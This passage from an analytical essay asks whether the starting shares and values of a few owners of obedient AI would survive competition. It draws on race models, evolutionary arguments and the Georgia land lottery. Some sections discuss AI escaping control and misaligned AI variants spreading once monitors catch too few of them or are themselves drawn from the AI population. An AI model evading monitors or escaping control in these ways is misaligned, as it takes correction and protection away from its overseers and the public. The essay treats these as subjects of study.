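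Several of his remedies, such as taxing savers and crushing the unscrupulous, change the terms on which owners compete and are not copied strategies. He also expects that in practice a large human majority would stop a minority from doing something bad. The first owners' values would still decide the outcome then, but only because enough owners who shared those values had acted together to restrain the rest.

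### How much planning an owner hands over

Dai mainly objected that nobody had justified treating the assumption as a default. An AI that follows its owner's wishes also acts on her mistakes, and she may not understand the subtle plans she needs to match. He compared her position to playing chess against a superhuman AI. She may know that her opponent is gaining better positions and still have no answer, except to hand every move to an AI that plays purely to win. Dai saw a basic tension between deferring to an owner and competing well over the long run, and he wanted a detailed account of how any system could do both.

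Christiano replied that he meant a broad wish, closer to "make me money, and leave me in control of it" than to an order to start a car company. The AI would interpret that wish as its owner would on reflection. At worst, he thought, it would look for plans useful for a wide range of goals, and so would gather resources at least as well as a rival's AI. Dai kept asking how such an AI could plan far ahead for its owner while leaving her decisions to her, and they did not reach agreement.

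So competition among the ten owners may not be neutral even if their AIs are loyal and equally capable. A giver who insists on approving every major decision could fall behind a keeper who approves none, as Kulveit and colleagues expect of firms that keep close human oversight. The cause would be her oversight rather than her generosity, since a keeper who wanted the same control would fall behind too. But if people who care about the public are more careful about delegating, the givers as a group have a disadvantage that better AI does not remove.

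Dai also suggested that the assumption makes more sense as a goal. He thought the goal was worth pursuing only if matching rivals' strategies would get people most of what they want, and if this is not too hard to achieve. Otherwise, he thought it would be better to seek a lead large enough to prevent dangerous rivals from arising, or to coordinate the world's governments.

### Selection for patience

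*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) reconstructs and criticises a related argument that Christiano made in 2013. Christiano argued that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such, because someone who wants to fill the future with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Selection has favoured selfish drives in animals, he said, because animals don't plan far ahead and cannot reliably pass on their values. A charitable foundation also struggles to pass on its values, because it has to hire from the general population and its staff slowly pull it back towards ordinary values. Capable planners who could choose their successors' values would be free of both limits, short foresight and unreliable inheritance of values.

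Among such planners, he argued, selection favours patience. Investors who wait end up richer than those who spend, and people who care about government a hundred years from now use their political influence to shape it, while others pursue victories today. Over a thousand years, influence would pass to those who had cared about the distant future, whatever they wanted from it.

Differences in patience complicate the claim that starting shares persist. Suppose that two of the six givers are willing to wait and the other four insist on giving now, while all four keepers reinvest everything. Over time the impatient givers' share of total wealth shrinks towards zero, and the two patient givers hold a third of the patient owners' wealth. The starting allocation still decides the outcome, but the givers' 33 per cent share among patient owners matters, rather than their 60 per cent share among all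 owners. Christiano was optimistic because he thought that people's long-run preferences, apart from their wishes for themselves, were mostly altruistic and not far from his own.

Crawford tests this optimism with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share grows in proportion to how far its rate of spreading exceeds the average. He starts with 1 per cent of people who care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values, and lets them spread 50 per cent faster than everyone else. This group reaches 60 per cent of the population in ten steps. He then adds fanatics, who also care about the long run but want something Christiano would hate. They start at 0.2 per cent and spread 20 per cent faster than the first group. Now the first group peaks at just over 20 per cent and declines, while the fanatics keep growing.

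Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but he finds it equally implausible that the humane group would always outpace every fanatical one. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval, and he gives Nazism in the 1930s and 1940s as an example. His model's results depend on assumed growth rates, which he says nobody has a principled way to estimate. The model also describes groups that grow mostly by recruiting, and there are few people to recruit among ten owners who keep their values. Fanatics would affect these owners mainly through persuasion and force.

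Crawford's other objection applies more directly when there are only a few owners. People who care about the long run and share Christiano's values may hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know how much could go wrong and are unsure what they would want on reflection. Someone with short-term goals can still have lasting effects, for example by reshaping institutions to suit himself. A giver who waits a century to choose wisely may find that an impatient rival has already done this. Waiting works in the investment example because the investor's savings are safe in the meantime.

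### Two civilisations and a trillionth

A small handicap has the longest time to add up in outer space, but Carl Shulman (2012) argues in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* that it would not matter even there. He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

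The Eudaimonians can put off creating happy lives until they have expanded, at nearly full speed, to the most distant galaxies they can reach. Until then, they differ from the Locusts only in the instructions their probes carry. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge, and Shulman guesses that instructions to do something worthwhile later would add perhaps one part in a billion to that store. Because the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, he estimates that the extra instructions might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion.

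Over a journey of ten billion light years, that penalty leaves them a hundredth of a light year behind, which light covers in less than four days. Shulman calls this negligible beside the random variation in how far apart stars are and which probes meteorites hit. If a penalty of that size translated directly into an edge in each contest, then by the rule of thumb from population genetics, luck would dominate until the number of blocks approached a trillion.

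The argument works only if the reachable universe is finite. With unlimited room, any penalty would eventually decide the outcome. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind and surrounded by Locusts. But distant galaxies are receding as the universe expands, and Shulman puts the reachable ones within a few billion light years, so the contest ends before the penalty can add up. He also expects little mutation, because computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

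The Locusts might also burn whole star systems to gain a little more speed. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would do the same at first, wherever it won them more resources than it used up. Extra speed is worth less as the universe fills, so they could stop well before the end, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. This strategy protects their share, but Shulman's reply doesn't establish how much the two sides would waste in total.

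Robin Hanson agreed in a comment on Shulman's essay that a group controlling much of the early frontier could control much of what is left unburned. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its star systems for its own ends only once those systems were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply in the same thread was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

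That answer moves the difficulty to the people who write the program. They must decide in advance to forgo nearly all the benefits for a very long time, and they must not change their minds before launch. Hanson's comment applies more strongly on Earth, where a giver among the ten owners lives among the people who would benefit from her gifts and has to refuse them again every year.

Both civilisations in Shulman's example also start together with equally good probes. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes a similar assumption about the distant future, when a million years of research have left technology almost unchanging and almost equally available to everyone. But in the first decades of powerful AI, one of ten owners may have better machines than the rest for a while, and that lead could matter far more than a trillionth.

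### Neutral contests and lucky ones

Shulman's comparison combines two separate reasons for expecting weak selection. One is that competition is neutral, because owners with different aims use the same means to pursue them. The other is that luck outweighs any small difference that remains. Shulman uses neutrality to reduce the penalty to a trillionth, and luck to dismiss what is left. Taylor and Christiano rely on neutrality. Taylor's symmetry condition is an exact form of it, and Christiano claimed it in 2013 only for patient owners. Yudkowsky's argument about companies rests on how rarely faithful copies replace failed firms, so it does not depend on neutrality.

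The two reasons break down in different circumstances. Luck stops protecting the givers when capacity moves in many small pieces or the contest lasts long enough. Neutrality does not weaken with numbers or time, but it fails as soon as some aim brings an advantage that others can't copy, such as a willingness to threaten ruin. Having only ten owners then helps little if the advantage is large.

The starting allocation determines the result of a neutral contest with little luck, but only the odds of each result when luck dominates.

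### When nobody can take what others hold

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes how the same conclusion can hold without neutrality or luck. Under defence dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, so weak owners can keep what they have against strong ones. In the model, blocks would then rarely change hands, so an edge in each exchange would have little effect and the first division of resources would last.

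Defence dominance on Earth has been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found new methods. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make defence dominance last, plausibly through the settlement of space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it with few resources, the starting distribution of star systems could persist indefinitely. Owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but what each could trade would still depend on what it started with.

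The opportunity might come early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots, which on arrival would build an industrial base and radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

He assumes that star systems would be easy to defend but doesn't claim to know it, and the argument is only as strong as that assumption. It also applies only to resources that somebody already holds. While systems remain unclaimed, an owner who expands faster gets more of them, so the contest that Shulman analysed comes first. Permanent possession would preserve the first owners' values only if the owners or their heirs kept those values. MacAskill thinks long lives and AI-enforced institutions could make that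 happen.

The stars would also first be divided some time after AI capacity was first allocated, and the two divisions could be very different. MacAskill expects that one country, or one group of allied countries, will probably become far more powerful than all others during a rapid acceleration in AI progress, because even a small lead could grow into a decisive one. In that case the ten owners' shares would not last until the stars were divided. The winner's decision about what to do with the stars would last, and a slight advantage at the beginning could have determined who won.

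If several owners survive until then, the method of dividing the stars could matter as much as their earlier shares. MacAskill considers a finders-keepers rule, which favours whoever is most powerful at the time, and an auction, which favours whoever is richest. Suppose the keepers' faster growth has brought them 64 per cent of all AI capacity by then. An auction would give them about 64 per cent of the star systems if they bid in line with their wealth, while an equal division among the ten owners would give them 40 per cent. MacAskill warns that a more principled procedure could also go badly if its principles were misguided, and that the people choosing the procedure may not be thinking about who will hold power in the long run.

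## The case that competition decides the outcome

Shulman, Taylor and MacAskill were asking who will end up holding what. Someone who worries about competition can accept that the six givers will keep their 60 per cent, but point out that they may stop giving in order to keep it. Competition would then have decided the outcome even though all six were still there.

### Two owners who never die

In a hypothetical case, two immortal owners have equal shares of AI capacity, and neither can take the other's. Each chooses whether to develop new AI systems cautiously or fast, and points measure how much each values the result. If both are cautious, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 1, because both suffer the resulting accidents and neither pulls ahead. If only one goes fast, that owner gets 4 and the cautious one gets 0.

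An owner who expects a cautious rival scores 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. An owner who expects a fast rival scores 1 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. Both therefore go fast and score 1 each, although both would prefer to be cautious together and score 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither owner has died, gone bankrupt or lost any share, so a record of their shares would show no selection.

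Greed gives owners a reason to go fast, since a lone fast owner does best of all, but fear alone is enough. If the lone fast owner's result drops from 4 to 2.5, neither owner wants to be the only one going fast. An owner who trusts her rival to be cautious then stays cautious too. But she gets 0 if she is wrong, so going fast becomes the better bet once she thinks the chance of a fast rival is above one in three. Both owners could prefer caution and still go fast because neither is sure of the other.

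What the owners want can still change the result. With the original numbers, going fast gains an owner exactly 1 point whatever her rival does. If she values caution for its own sake at more than 1 point, she stays cautious. If she values it at less, she goes fast and regrets it. When both owners value caution at more than 1 point, they get 3 points each.

The more an owner gains by going fast alone, the more it must value caution in itself to stay cautious. If the lone fast owner gets 10 points instead of 4, an owner with a cautious rival must value caution at more than 7 points. An owner who resists ordinary commercial temptation might not resist the chance to dominate the world. One owner's scruples also don't stop another from going fast, so where a single reckless owner is enough to cause the harm, every owner must be scrupulous enough. If each of ten owners has a 90 per cent chance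 of being so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are is only 35 per cent. By contrast, a fine of more than 1 point for going fast would make caution the better choice for both owners in the original example, whatever they value. This is the main reason to change the terms of competition before worrying about who competes.

### A race with more than two runners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams give up when they race to build the first powerful AI and the winner gains the most. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides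 the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team trims its safety a little, it becomes more likely to win, and it values that more the more it dislikes its rivals. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams those cases are only 1/n of the total, so a team in a crowded race has less to lose by cutting corners. Balancing the two effects gives a safety level of

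$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or total safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The teams have enmity 0.5, meaning they value a rival's success half as much as their own.

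| Ceiling on capability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5, because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Knowledge also adds to the danger, since teams that know nothing about capability are the safest in every row of the table.

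The disaster in this model is an AI that escapes control, which can't happen in the ten-owner case because that case assumes AI obeys. But the same reasoning applies to any harm that comes from going faster, such as accidents at badly run plants or neglect of people who no longer earn wages. It doesn't require selection, because all the teams want the same things and run only one race. The first owners' values still matter, mainly through the enmity in the formula, which is how badly each owner would take a rival's victory. At zero enmity, nobody cuts corners.

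When AI has few owners, selection is weaker relative to chance, and in this model competitive pressure is usually weaker too. But two teams with moderate enmity can still face a 56 per cent chance of disaster.

### Companies whose owners all wish they would stop

Replacing one team in the race with another that has the same enmity toward its rivals would change nothing, because the new team would face the same incentives. The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar claim about whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. He calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it runs much the same way whoever carries out its parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, explains that the roles in a market, such as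 producer and consumer, account for these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. An observer can learn more from whether there are monopolies, unions or effective regulators than from the character of any one company.

Critch described one such process when readers asked for details. A company's board puts an AI in charge and meets with it regularly to check that its goals still match the board's. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI, which follows instructions throughout, warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less closely. Other boards do the same for the same reason, though each wishes the rest would stop.

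One reader objected that this doesn't explain why the owners would lose out. Competition may force every company to produce and reinvest as much as possible, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A company faithful to its shareholders can reinvest as much as any other and pay them later, which is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to business. Critch accepted that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run. His concern was the early years, when several AI powers are growing quickly at once. He expected companies that aimed only to acquire more to outgrow the others before anyone agreed to restrain them.

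With that answer he moved from competitive pressure to selection, and neither side estimated how large the early advantage would be. He also relied partly on imperfect obedience. Critch treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and small errors can multiply. If each step kept 99.99 per cent of the original aim, almost none of it would be left after a million steps. That is a reason to doubt that AI will obey, but it doesn't show what happens if it does. The story of the boards still holds if AI obeys, because there the owners themselves gave up the checks.

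### Futures that almost nobody would choose

The two immortal owners, stuck at 1 point each when both would have accepted 3, are a small example of an evolutionary future, one shaped by competition rather than choice. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi doesn't assume that such a future would be bad. His definition excludes competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that fully satisfy nobody but that the dominant actors could have agreed to beforehand.

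Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have decided together.

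Farming spread through both selection, as farmers replaced some foragers, and pressure, as other foragers took up farming. But a very large number of small groups competed for thousands of years, and farming's advantage lasted throughout. The Moran process also predicts that an advantage outweighs chance under those conditions, so the spread of farming is weak evidence about whether selection would be strong among ten secure owners. The foragers who switched are the better guide, because pressure can work on ten owners as well as on ten thousand bands.

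Assadi admits that competition looks weak now. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage over their rivals.

He gives two reasons why this may be temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, so they can spend on things that bring no competitive benefit. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it down until nobody has a surplus. Technology has also been changing too fast for selection to keep up. By the time one way of organising an army or a company has proved successful, the conditions that favoured it have gone. If technology settles down, the same practices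 could stay advantageous long enough to displace the alternatives.

Stable technology would restore one of Yudkowsky's conditions for strong selection, that the same trait stays useful. The argument from population growth applies less well to the ten owners. Obedient AIs multiply only when an owner orders more of them, so population growth would use up the owners' surplus only if something else, such as fear of one another, made them keep building.

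Evolution has so far given humans a muddle of desires that usually lead to descendants. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants, because a clear aim guides them better in varied circumstances. He expects this of biological and artificial descendants alike, and thinks that governments would change only how it happens. Under a dictator, for example, selection would favour those who win the dictator's support and use it to reproduce. The only exception he sees is a government strong enough to halt evolution across the whole civilisation, and he thinks that would not be worth the resulting stagnation. His prediction depends on there being enough selection, which is in doubt when owners are few and last a long time.

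Assadi is less pessimistic, and describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that help in competition but lead somewhere nobody wants. It might arise by consent or by conquest, and uneven growth could make conquest possible. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a similar change might take a country from 15 per cent to 95.
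- Strong coordination among several powers could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered places and moving along one place each day. They policed the system themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its rivals, as the sea once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers who couldn't reach them. Assadi puts plans to compete now and pursue one's real aims later under this heading, because such plans need a time when it is safe to stop competing.

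If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability can be no lower than the probability that all three fail:

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defence})$$

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Assadi supplies no figures, but the arithmetic is demanding. Someone who gives each condition an even chance must accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, she must think each condition about 80 per cent likely, or be nearly certain of one of them. (Assadi would lower the result to allow for human extinction or a takeover by AI, either of which could come first.)

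The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if none of the three conditions holds. Anyone who thinks that owners can copy each other's strategies, or that luck outweighs every advantage when there are few owners, will reject that premise. Assadi also raises the problem that if competition leaves little room for deliberate choice, deliberate attempts to restrain it may achieve little. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose its failures.

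### When machines no longer need people

Competition can also act on the AI systems themselves. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether humans and AI could stay on good terms because each needs the other, a relationship that biologists call mutualism. In his model, the two sides bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for humans and could produce 70 per cent of its full output without their help would give up at most the other 30 per cent to keep that help. If people need 10 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, the exchange can protect them only until the AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone. After that, they stay as well off only if the AI cares about them or if they can still impose large enough costs on it.

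Mohseni notes that where AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. The public in the ten-owner case is already in that position and can rely only on the givers' care.

Care may then be a disadvantage. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some resources to humans and misaligned ones leave none, so misaligned variants spread unless their expected penalty exceeds the share that aligned ones give up. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10 per cent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40 per cent of what each holds. The expected penalty is 20 per cent, so misalignment dies out. If the monitors catch only one in five, the penalty falls to 8 per cent and misalignment spreads. If the monitors come from the AI population,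 there is also a tipping point. In the first example, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half of the population, because too few honest monitors are left.

Mohseni also computed an example in which AI gradually becomes more capable and needs people less. Mutualism ended earlier with selection among variants than with a fixed mix, and even earlier when selection was faster. It ended sooner still without sanctions, while evaluations that stayed accurate as capability grew delayed its end.

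In a second computed example, a small group controlled something the AI depended on, such as computing and its supply chain. That group stayed better off than before AI, even if the AI cared nothing for it, until the AI could do almost entirely without it. Everyone else needed the AI to care about them much earlier, but the example assumed that they also had less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The AI has to pay a supplier it cannot replace, whereas suppliers that offer the same thing undercut one another until they gain nothing from the bargain.

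These examples show what can happen under chosen numbers, not how likely it is. They also involve selection among AI variants rather than owners, and an owner whose AIs obey can decide which variants to run. If the same rule applied to owners, keepers would gain on givers unless some penalty outweighed what the givers give away. But the rule leaves out luck, which could hide that advantage for a long time among ten owners. The second example also partly supports the rival view, since controlling computing from the start protected the small group.

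David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies similar reasoning to governments. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he doesn't especially fear one party taking power and keeping it. He expects competition eventually to force whichever party governs to disempower the population. He thinks that once 30 or 40 per cent of people have no work and unlimited time to protest, a state that allows protest as freely as today would collapse, and governments that restrict civil liberties would have an advantage. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that humans keep a small income from the machine economy for ever.

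### Why would the people at the top lose?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that markets and competition could take power from ordinary people and leave it with a few owners and officials, even if nobody set out to seize it. He doubts that those few would lose power as well. A small number of countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If AI obeys, each of those people can have an assistant that truthfully explains where events are heading, so he thinks they are unlikely to compete so hard that they all lose. He guesses that everyone losing power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

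He also expects the same rivals to face each other repeatedly, and this changes the two-owner example. Suppose each owner stays cautious until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever. An owner who goes fast first earns 4 points once and 1 in every later round, while one who stays cautious earns 3 every round. Caution is the better choice if the owner gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before it, a condition immortal owners should easily meet. This solution fails if the owners cannot see what each other is doing, or if one round of going fast wins the contest permanently, as in the race model.

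Davidson then argued against his own view. Companies might stop offering truthful AI, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems can embarrass the companies that make them. Governments might want AI that justifies what they are already doing. The few people who still sought the truth could keep their wealth growing, but they might hold less than 1 per cent of the total, and they couldn't win a majority by copying themselves if a vote decided how to use the stars. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't rate the danger highly.

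Checking what a rival is doing may be hard as well. Davidson suggests that before one country's AI could vouch for another's, it would have to inspect the other AI's training data and code, and the second country might refuse for fear of spying. As a warning, Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest for software that would appear to inspect nuclear warheads honestly while secretly cheating. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a weapon, so a country could claim credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

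A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answered Davidson by questioning who really controls a state or a large company. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution, he argued, and institutions will have AIs that serve their own interests. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it. Charles I was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. On that reading, the history resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual loss of control. Davidson's argument covers presidents and chief executives only if they are the ones instructing the AI.

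### Two rival teams

In a separate debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant illustrated the disagreement with two teams, each made up of humans and AI. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at that point survives. The participant predicted that team A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in control.

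His opponent questioned why only one team could survive, and whether B's disadvantage would keep growing. If AI reliably obeys, he argued, B's AI can seek power just as A's does, while letting the humans decide how to use what it gains. Keeping the humans alive would take few resources, so B would have almost a 50 per cent chance of winning.

He worked out a harder case, in which obedience is not yet assured. Suppose that B's head start over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and that B spends one month making its AI safe. B wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's humans end up in control in one case out of six. He thought B would have to make this sacrifice only once. The other participant expected that it would always be possible to gain speed by giving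 up some safety, partly because checking that an AI is trustworthy takes a lot of work even when the AI is trustworthy. If B had to give up a month in each of five such races, it would win all five less than half a per cent of the time, even if its safety work never failed.

The same question arises for a country that supports its people while a rival spends everything on power. One participant put the cost of feeding all humans at about 1 per cent of world output. Another replied that letting them live as comfortably as today would take something like the whole of today's output, though that would be a smaller fraction of a larger economy. If an economy that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent a year, and growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on people, a country that spends 1 per cent will be about 91 per cent as large as its rival after a century, assuming the two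 start equal. One that spends a fifth will be only 16 per cent as large. A country could therefore feed its people and nearly keep up, but the six givers, who want to give away most of what their machines produce, would fall far behind unless the keepers had to give too.

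## Do starting positions persist? Evidence from lotteries, experiments and simulations

There is no direct evidence on whether the givers among ten owners of obedient AI would keep their 60 per cent over a century. The evidence on whether a head start lasts comes instead from a land lottery in nineteenth-century Georgia, experiments on bacteria in flasks, and computer models of AI populations. In most of these cases, the answer depends on how long the researchers kept watching.

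### Wealth out of a drum

In 1832 the state of Georgia used a lottery to give away land that it was taking from the Cherokee Nation. Almost every white man who had lived in the state for three years took part, and husbands and fathers had two draws. Officials randomly matched about 85,000 slips bearing names with 18,309 plots of 160 acres and enough blanks to make up the difference. A winner paid $18 to register his claim and could sell it without seeing the land. Since only luck separated the winners from the losers, a later difference between the two groups should be an effect of the head start.

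In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2013) traced more than 14,000 men who had been eligible for the land lottery and compared the wealth of winners and losers in the 1850 census. Eighteen years after the draw, the winners were on average about $700 richer, a difference close to the median wealth of the time and equal to roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that a winning plot was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, so the average winner had at least kept his windfall.

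The gain was very uneven. The poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers, and nearly all the extra wealth was in the upper half of the distribution. Bleakley and Ferrie suspect that some men were worse at holding on to wealth because they were impatient, could not manage a farm or took reckless risks, but they can't tell which of these mattered most. They also compare whole groups, so they can't prove that the winners who ended up poor would have been poor anyway. If their explanation is right, the random allocation soon became less random, because how much men kept of what they won depended on their traits.

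*Shocking Behavior*, by the same economists (Bleakley and Ferrie 2015), followed the sons and grandchildren through later censuses and found no detectable benefit. If each winner had divided his winnings among his children, each child would have been about $140 richer. The winners' sons were not measurably richer than the losers' sons in 1860 or 1870. The estimates are too rough to rule out a $140 gain firmly, but they do rule out much larger gains. The Civil War wiped out the wealth that Georgians held in enslaved people, but it cannot explain this result, because the advantage was already missing in 1860. The winners' grandchildren were no more literate than other children in 1880, and slightly less likely to be in school.

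Two weaknesses in the data make small effects hard to detect. No list of participants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie identified winners by matching names, and some matches must be wrong. They also found only 37 per cent of the sons in the 1870 census. But when they repeated the matching on men who had been living in South Carolina, the supposed winners were no richer than the rest, so the method doesn't seem to create differences by itself.

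Wealth did run in families in Georgia during these years. A man whose father had been twice as rich as another's in 1850 tended to be an estimated 9 to 21 per cent richer himself in 1870. Since money won by luck did not give sons the same advantage, the researchers attribute the similarity in wealth between fathers and sons to characteristics that families share and pass down.

Applied to the ten owners, the lottery gives some support to both positions. The average winner kept his gain while he held it himself, which supports those who care most about the first allocation. Yet the gain depended on what kind of person held it and did not clearly survive inheritance. But a winner's estate was divided among about five children, while a company or a state doesn't split up when its head dies. Obedient AI could also supply the skill at managing property that some winners may have lacked. For both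 reasons, a head start in AI capacity should last longer than one in land in Georgia. A winner of one plot among 18,309 also had no say over taxes or land law, while an owner with a tenth of the world's AI capacity probably would. Eighteen years is a short test, though, since pure chance takes about 170 years to halve the diversity among ten owners in the simple model.

The lottery also ended an older starting position, the Cherokee's hold on their land. The Cherokee fought their eviction in the courts until 1838, when Georgia and the federal government drove them out on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. The lottery's rules excluded Native Americans, enslaved people and free people of colour. White winners had something like defence dominance against one another, because the law made a plot much easier to hold than to take, but the Cherokee had no such protection against the state.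 A study of the winners alone would therefore make property in Georgia look more secure than it was.

### Boundaries that outlasted the owners

Georgia opened almost three-quarters of its territory through eight lotteries, and surveyors used different grids in different areas, so some plots had 40 acres and others 490. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2014), a draft marked preliminary, examines how long those plot sizes affected the farms that people actually ran. It compares the lottery area with a belt of land up to 200 kilometres beyond it, where settlers had acquired land piecemeal and mostly chosen how much to take.

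For 50 to 80 years after a lottery, each extra acre in the original plot was associated with about one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had halved by 1900 and fallen to about a tenth by 1930, and it disappeared about 150 years after the land opened. The badly sized plots lowered land values in the lottery area by an estimated 20 per cent or so in 1880, so the farmers had good reason to change them.

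Farmers could not easily change the size of their farms, because a farm works best as a single piece of land and the adjoining land already had owners. Suppose that every farm in a district is 10 acres too small, and that a farmer's loss, in units, is the square of his shortfall in acres. A farmer who buys 10 acres from his neighbour eliminates his loss of 100 units. The neighbour is now 20 acres short, and his loss rises from 100 units to 400. He would want at least 300 for the land, three times what it is worth to the buyer, so they don't trade. One farmer could buy out another, but a neighbour who knows that the whole plan depends on him can hold out for most of the gain.

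The original division of the land into plots lasted for generations, but ownership changed quickly through sales that cost little. Bleakley and Ferrie cite an estimate for four counties that only 12 per cent of landowners had won the plot they occupied.

Smith (2026), in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, found that the effects of large holdings also persisted. He used a checkerboard formula that made the first allocation of frontier land close to random. Where the formula had produced more concentrated ownership, land today is worth 4.5 per cent less and has 23 per cent less fixed capital on it. These effects are between 23 and 64 per cent as large as they were about 150 years earlier. If they faded at a steady rate, they halved every 70 to 230 years. Smith attributes them to large owners letting their land to tenants for a share of the crop, under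 contracts that gave the owners little reason to invest.

AI capacity also comes in pieces that work best together, such as chips, a building and a supply of power. If the comparison with land holds, owners may trade whole data centres fairly often, while the number and size of the pieces change slowly. That would affect the odds in the simple model, which depend heavily on how many separate blocks of capacity can change hands. A policy that shaped the pieces at the start could then have a longer effect than one that chose who held them first. The comparison is weakest on wear, because owners have to replace their chips every few years and can reorganise when they do, whereas land lasts and Georgian farmers had no similar need to redraw their boundaries.

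### Thirty-six repetitions of history

Georgia held its lotteries once, so nobody can see what would have happened with other winners. Biologists can avoid this problem by running the same history many times. Michael Travisano and colleagues published such an experiment in 1995, using the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

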